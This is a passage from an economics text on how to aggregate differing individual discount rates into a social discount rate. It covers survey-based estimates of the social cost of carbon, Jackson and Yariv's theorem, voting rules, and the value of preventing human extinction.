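Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, applied the averaging method to the general public. They used Global Preference Survey answers from 79,273 people in 76 countries to calculate a social cost of carbon from each person's preferences. The average was $30.5 per tonne of carbon, in 2010 dollars. When they averaged the preferences first and did the calculation once, they got $5.4. The social cost of carbon is a sum of discounted damages, so averaging it across people has the same effect as averaging their discount factors. The median was only about $7, so a patient minority accounts for most of the average.

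The survey gives index scores for patience and risk-taking, not values of δ and γ, so Dong and colleagues converted the scores with a linear formula. They chose the formula so that the 5th and 95th percentiles of the *national averages* matched those of the individual economists in Drupp and colleagues' survey, and they ruled out negative values of δ and γ.

This conversion probably inflates the result. Little of the variation in patience is between countries, so patience varies about 2.7 times as widely among individuals as among national averages. If the national averages already cover the economists' range, many individuals must fall outside it, and the formula gives those at the patient end a discount rate of exactly zero. Dong and colleagues find that the gap grows with the share of people at zero. The method also mixes judgements with tastes, because it uses economists' policy advice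 to set the scale for how ordinary people feel about waiting a year for money.

Other assumptions change the size of the gap but not its direction. When Dong and colleagues weighted countries by population in the conversion, the two figures were $26.1 and $1.8. When they used only Western Europe and North America, which are closer to the economists' background, the figures were $36.1 and $8.8. Across all their variants, averaging at the end instead of the beginning multiplied the social cost of carbon by 2.7 to 195.

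### Government schedules

By 2014, the governments of Britain, France, Norway and Denmark used falling discount rates, according to Cropper and colleagues. The British schedule, adopted in 2003, starts at 3.5 percent and falls in steps to 1 percent. The Treasury derived the starting rate from the Ramsey rule and the speed of the fall from a study of how American bond yields had varied. In 2005, a French expert group recommended 4 percent for the first 30 years and 2 percent after that. It described this as broadly consistent with δ = 1 percent, γ = 2 and a one-in-three chance that growth would be 0.5 percent instead of 2 percent. Those figures imply a rate of either 2 or 5 percent, with an average of 4. France has since lowered its rates. Gollier and colleagues report that by 2022 it was using 1.2 percent for safe projects and adjusting the rate for the risk of others. The British and French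 schedules rested on uncertainty about growth or interest rates, as in Weitzman's 1998 argument, and not on differences in patience among citizens.

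## Goods that cannot be divided, and the survival of humanity

The collective rate in Gollier and Zeckhauser's theorem falls because Sam consumes more now and Ruth consumes more later. They can't trade the survival of humanity this way, because in any given year they either both have it or both lack it. In Pakhnin's example, villagers can divide a meadow into plots and each graze his own at a pace that suits his patience, but they can't divide a fishing ground, because the fish move about. They could cap the total catch and trade quotas, but trading would settle only who catches the fish. They would still have to agree on the size of the cap, which is what patient and impatient villagers disagree about.

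The theorem also assumes that the same people are present throughout. Most people who would benefit from humanity's survival in 200 years are not yet born, so they have nothing to trade and no recorded preferences. Whether they are ever born may depend on the decision.

### Averaging without a trade

A planner can still add up Ruth's and Sam's wellbeing. If a benefit reaches both alike, her discount factor is the weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, her rate falls just as it did when they shared income and had logarithmic utility. The curvature γ no longer matters, because a common benefit isn't divided into shares that can shift between them. A common benefit in year 200 has a weight of 0.068 whatever γ is, compared with 0.035 for shared income at γ = 2.

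Suppose a project takes one unit of wellbeing from each of them today and gives each 10 units in 100 years. Ruth values the return at 3.7 units and Sam at 0.07. The average is 1.9, so the planner goes ahead, even though Sam gives up one unit for something he considers nearly worthless.

Charging the more patient person more would restore part of the trade. If Ruth paid both units, she would still benefit, and Sam would gain slightly without paying anything. But taxes don't depend on patience, and if they did, everyone would have a reason to claim to be impatient. Without such payments, the planner has to judge how much Sam's loss matters compared with Ruth's gain, because efficiency alone doesn't determine this.

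The most patient member's eventual dominance also depends on each person having a constant discount rate. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, studied people whose own impatience falls with the horizon. If Ruth's discount factor is 1/(1 + 0.01*t*) and Sam's is 1/(1 + 0.05*t*), the average comes to resemble 1/(1 + 0.0167*t*), where 0.0167 is the harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.05. Sam therefore keeps some influence however far ahead the planner looks.

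### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Ruth and Sam each discount at a constant rate and never reverse a plan. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) asked whether a planner acting for such people could be equally consistent while respecting unanimity, meaning that she prefers one plan to another whenever every member does. They proved that she can do both only if she adopts one member's discount rate. If no two members have the same rate, she has to adopt that member's preferences entirely. They call such a planner "dictatorial".

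Their proof constructs a plan that every member likes but that a planner with a compromise rate rejects. For Ruth and Sam, such a plan could give each of them 5 units of wellbeing today, take away 50 in year 50 and give them 100 in year 100.

| Present value | Today | Year 50 | Year 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (1%) | +5.0 | −30.3 | +36.8 | +11.5 |
| Sam (5%) | +5.0 | −4.1 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
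| Planner (3%) | +5.0 | −11.2 | +5.0 | −1.2 |

Ruth accepts the loss in year 50 for the sake of the gain in year 100, while Sam cares mainly about the 5 units today. The planner cares enough about year 50 to mind the loss, but too little about year 100 for the gain to make up for it. If she averaged the discount factors instead, she would accept the plan, but her discount rate would fall with the horizon and she might later reverse her decisions.

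Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people behave in the planner's position. Sixty subjects chose payments for groups of three whose members had different discount factors. In one choice, a payment of 105 now was worth 105 to each of two members, while 160 a period later was worth 32 to one and 144 to the other. Leaving out the third member, who got 80 either way, the earlier payment has the higher total, 210 to 176. When both payments are postponed by one period, the later one has the higher total, 136 to 116. More than a third of the subjects switched from the earlier payment to the later one when both were postponed. Over all such choices, three-quarters of the subjects were more impatient about the near future than about the distant future, and only one of the 60 was consistent.

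The experiment is weaker evidence of broken plans than that figure suggests. The experimenters imitated delay by giving coloured tokens different cash values for different members, so nobody actually waited. Millner and Heal object that participants made each choice once and for all. To test time consistency, experimenters would have to carry out the first stage of a plan and then ask the same planner whether she wanted to continue. The results do show that people asked to choose for a mixed group rarely apply a single constant discount rate.

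### Ways around the theorem

Millner and Heal reply that the theorem assumes fixed weights, and that a planner who updates them can average the discount factors and still keep to her plan. Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, find this too permissive, because if preferences may change with the date in any way, a planner can make any ranking consistent by committing to it on the first day.

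Common goods raise a further difficulty. In Millner and Heal's example, the impatient twin lost her claim to the remaining inheritance because she had already spent her share. Sam has had no more of the stable climate than Ruth has, yet by year 100 the planner would give his preferences a weight of 2 percent. His great-grandchildren could fairly object that he had received nothing in return for his lost influence.

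Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, instead require the planner to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone in every generation shares it, including people not yet born. She can then use a constant discount rate without ignoring anyone.

In a hypothetical family, each generation gives the next generation's wellbeing 60 percent of the weight it gives its own, and the generation after that 36 percent. The planner wants the second generation to count 80 percent as much as the first. The first generation's concern for its children supplies 60 percentage points, and the second generation's concern for itself can supply the other 20. If she wanted only 50 percent, she would have to give the second generation's preferences a negative weight. Counting future people's preferences therefore makes her more patient than the family.

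How patient she must be depends on whether people have the same utility function. If they do, any constant rate below that of the least patient member is low enough over a limited number of generations, which for Ruth and Sam means under 5 percent. If their utility functions differ, as Feng and Ke think is typical, the rate must be below that of the *most* patient member once the horizon is long enough, which means under 1 percent. Feng and Ke take this as support for a rate near zero.

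In their model, however, every generation exists whatever the planner does. In a choice about extinction, later generations exist under only one of the options, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to prefer that option. The planner first has to decide whether it is a loss if people who could have lived never do, and she cannot settle that by any method of combining discount rates.

Other economists keep a constant rate by requiring the planner to respect unanimity in fewer cases. In *Decreasing Impatience*, Chambers, Echenique and Miller (2021) justify taking the geometric mean of discount factors, which gives Ruth and Sam a constant rate of 3 percent. Their planner has to respect unanimity only when choosing between single rewards, each received on one date, so she may reject the three-date plan in the table. This is a serious limitation when the good is humanity's survival, because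 survival brings benefits every year.

Voting can also produce a constant rate. Suppose a third member, whose rate is 3 percent, joins Ruth and Sam. If they vote over whole plans, Ruth and Sam can outvote the third member with the three-date plan, and some other majority can then overturn the result. Pakhnin describes a procedure he developed with Borissov and Puppe, in which people vote each year only on what fraction of a common resource to use. With a fixed stock of oil and logarithmic utility, Ruth would use 1 percent of what remains, the third member 3 percent and Sam 4.9 percent. Every year, a majority prefers 3 percent to any higher or lower figure, so the group behaves like its median member.

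This satisfies Jackson and Yariv's conditions because the median member is a "dictator" in their sense. Nobody chose that person in advance, and a different electorate would have a different median. But the outcome would be the same if Ruth's rate were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and the unborn have no vote.

Pakhnin worries that such a vote would value future generations even less than market rates do. He also reports experiments in which groups were more patient than individuals. In one by Denant-Boemont and colleagues, 42 percent of individual decisions were patient, compared with 81 percent of those made by groups of five. Groups in such experiments exchange information before deciding, so the voting models may overstate how impatient a real electorate would be.

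Hayashi and Lombardi derive a broader family of rules that includes the median. They argue that a person's patience depends partly on upbringing and education, so a planner should follow unanimity only when everyone does better whichever member's discount rate is used. If she also treats members alike and never lets a small change in their rates cause a jump in hers, her rate must be what they call a generalised median. For the group of three, this could be 1, 3 or 5 percent, so most of the disagreement remains.

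### Why impatience might not count at all

Whether the planner averages discount factors, takes a vote or follows one member, she starts from how impatient the members are. Ramsey thought that discounting later enjoyments was "ethically indefensible" and put it down to a weakness of the imagination. On this view, Sam's impatience gives her no reason to care less about someone else. He bears the consequences himself if he spends his pension early, but if she applies his 5 percent discount rate to people born in 200 years, the consequences fall on them.

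Millner and Heal show how a planner could separate the two questions. She would add up the lifetime wellbeing of everyone born at any date, using each person's impatience only within that person's own life. She would choose the weights on people born at different dates on ethical grounds, ignoring what living people think their descendants are worth. Such a planner is time-consistent. Millner and Heal point out that this is a lot to ask of living citizens, who would have to discard their own views about the future when deciding how much oil to extract.

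The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected that zero discounting can be self-defeating. If investment always pays, each generation does more good by saving than by consuming, and nobody ever enjoys the proceeds. Koopmans, as quoted by Pakhnin, called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". The problem is more severe when γ is lower. With a constant return on capital and no impatience, the best plan saves a fraction 1/γ of income, provided γ is above 1. That is half of income at γ = 2 and a quarter at γ = 4, and it approaches all income as γ falls towards 1. These large sacrifices would benefit descendants who are richer than the savers.

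Hayashi and Lombardi note that Kenneth Arrow accepted Koopmans's case for discounting future people's welfare. They also cite Graciela Chichilnisky and colleagues, who later found that the logical inconsistency behind his case disappears if the planner discounts for the chance of extinction, as Stern did, and makes two further assumptions.

### The value of an unending future

A constant benefit that lasts for ever, discounted at a constant rate δ, is worth 1/δ years of the present benefit. Survival is therefore worth 100 years to Ruth and 20 to Sam. Averaging their discount factors with equal weights gives 60 years, while a constant 3 percent rate gives 33. The gap is much larger for a single benefit in year 200, which is worth 27 times as much under averaging as under the constant rate. The gap is smaller for survival because survival also brings benefits in the early decades, when the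 two methods give nearly the same discount factors.

Even this gain depends on equal weights. With weights proportional to δ (one-sixth for Ruth and five-sixths for Sam), the value is 33 years, the same as at a constant 3 percent. Similarly, in Gollier and Zeckhauser's example of a large population with a mean rate of 5 percent, the collective rate tends to zero, but an unending benefit is worth only 20 years, the same as at a constant 5 percent.

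A rate that tends to zero therefore doesn't necessarily make survival infinitely valuable. With a mean of 4 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percent, Weitzman's gamma curve values a constant, unending benefit at about 57 times its annual amount, compared with 25 times at a constant 4 percent. In general, the multiple is μ/(μ² − σ²) when the standard deviation σ is smaller than the mean μ. If σ is as large as μ or larger, the value is infinite because too many of the rates lie close to zero.

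A single rate of exactly zero has the same effect, however small its weight. Many of the experts in Drupp and colleagues' survey recommended zero, so averaging the experts' discount factors would put no limit on the value of survival, whatever positive rates the others recommended.

A constant yearly chance of extinction restores a limit, because it adds to everyone's rate.

| Years of present benefit | No yearly risk | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
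|---|---|---|---|
| Sam (5%) | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Constant 3% | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Ruth and Sam, averaged equally | 60 | 55 | 33 |
| Ruth (1%) | 100 | 91 | 50 |
| No impatience | no limit | 1,000 | 100 |

At Stern's extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, replacing a constant 3 percent rate of impatience with the average raises the value of survival by about 70 percent. Removing impatience altogether raises it 31-fold. If the risk is 1 percent a year, even a planner with no impatience values the future at only 100 years. Estimates of the yearly risk then matter about as much as the ethics of discounting.

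If the planner doesn't know the yearly risk, she should average the chances of survival under each possibility. The risk is a matter of fact, so this step requires no trade or compromise between values. With no impatience and an equal chance that the risk is 0.1 or 1 percent a year, the future is worth 550 years, three times its value at the average risk. Anchugina and colleagues describe a model by Peter Sozou in which the unknown risk follows an exponential distribution. The average chance of survival then falls so slowly that the expected length of the future is infinite.

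These values can be used to calculate what preventing extinction is worth. If there is no other risk of extinction, lowering this year's chance by one percentage point is worth 0.6 years of present benefit to a planner who averages Ruth's and Sam's discount factors, and 0.33 years at a constant 3 percent. Even at Sam's discount rate, it is worth 0.2 years. If the catastrophe would come in 20 years, preventing it for certain is worth 45 years of present benefit to the averaging planner and 18 at a constant 3 percent. The same method applies to a pandemic, an asteroid or an AI system, though the probability and date differ.

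All these figures are based on a constant yearly benefit. If total wellbeing grew by 0.5 percent a year, because there were more people or because each lived better, the average for Ruth and Sam would rise from 60 years to 111, and the figure at a constant 3 percent discount rate would rise from 33 to 40. If growth were 1 percent a year forever, the value to Ruth would be infinite, and so would the average.
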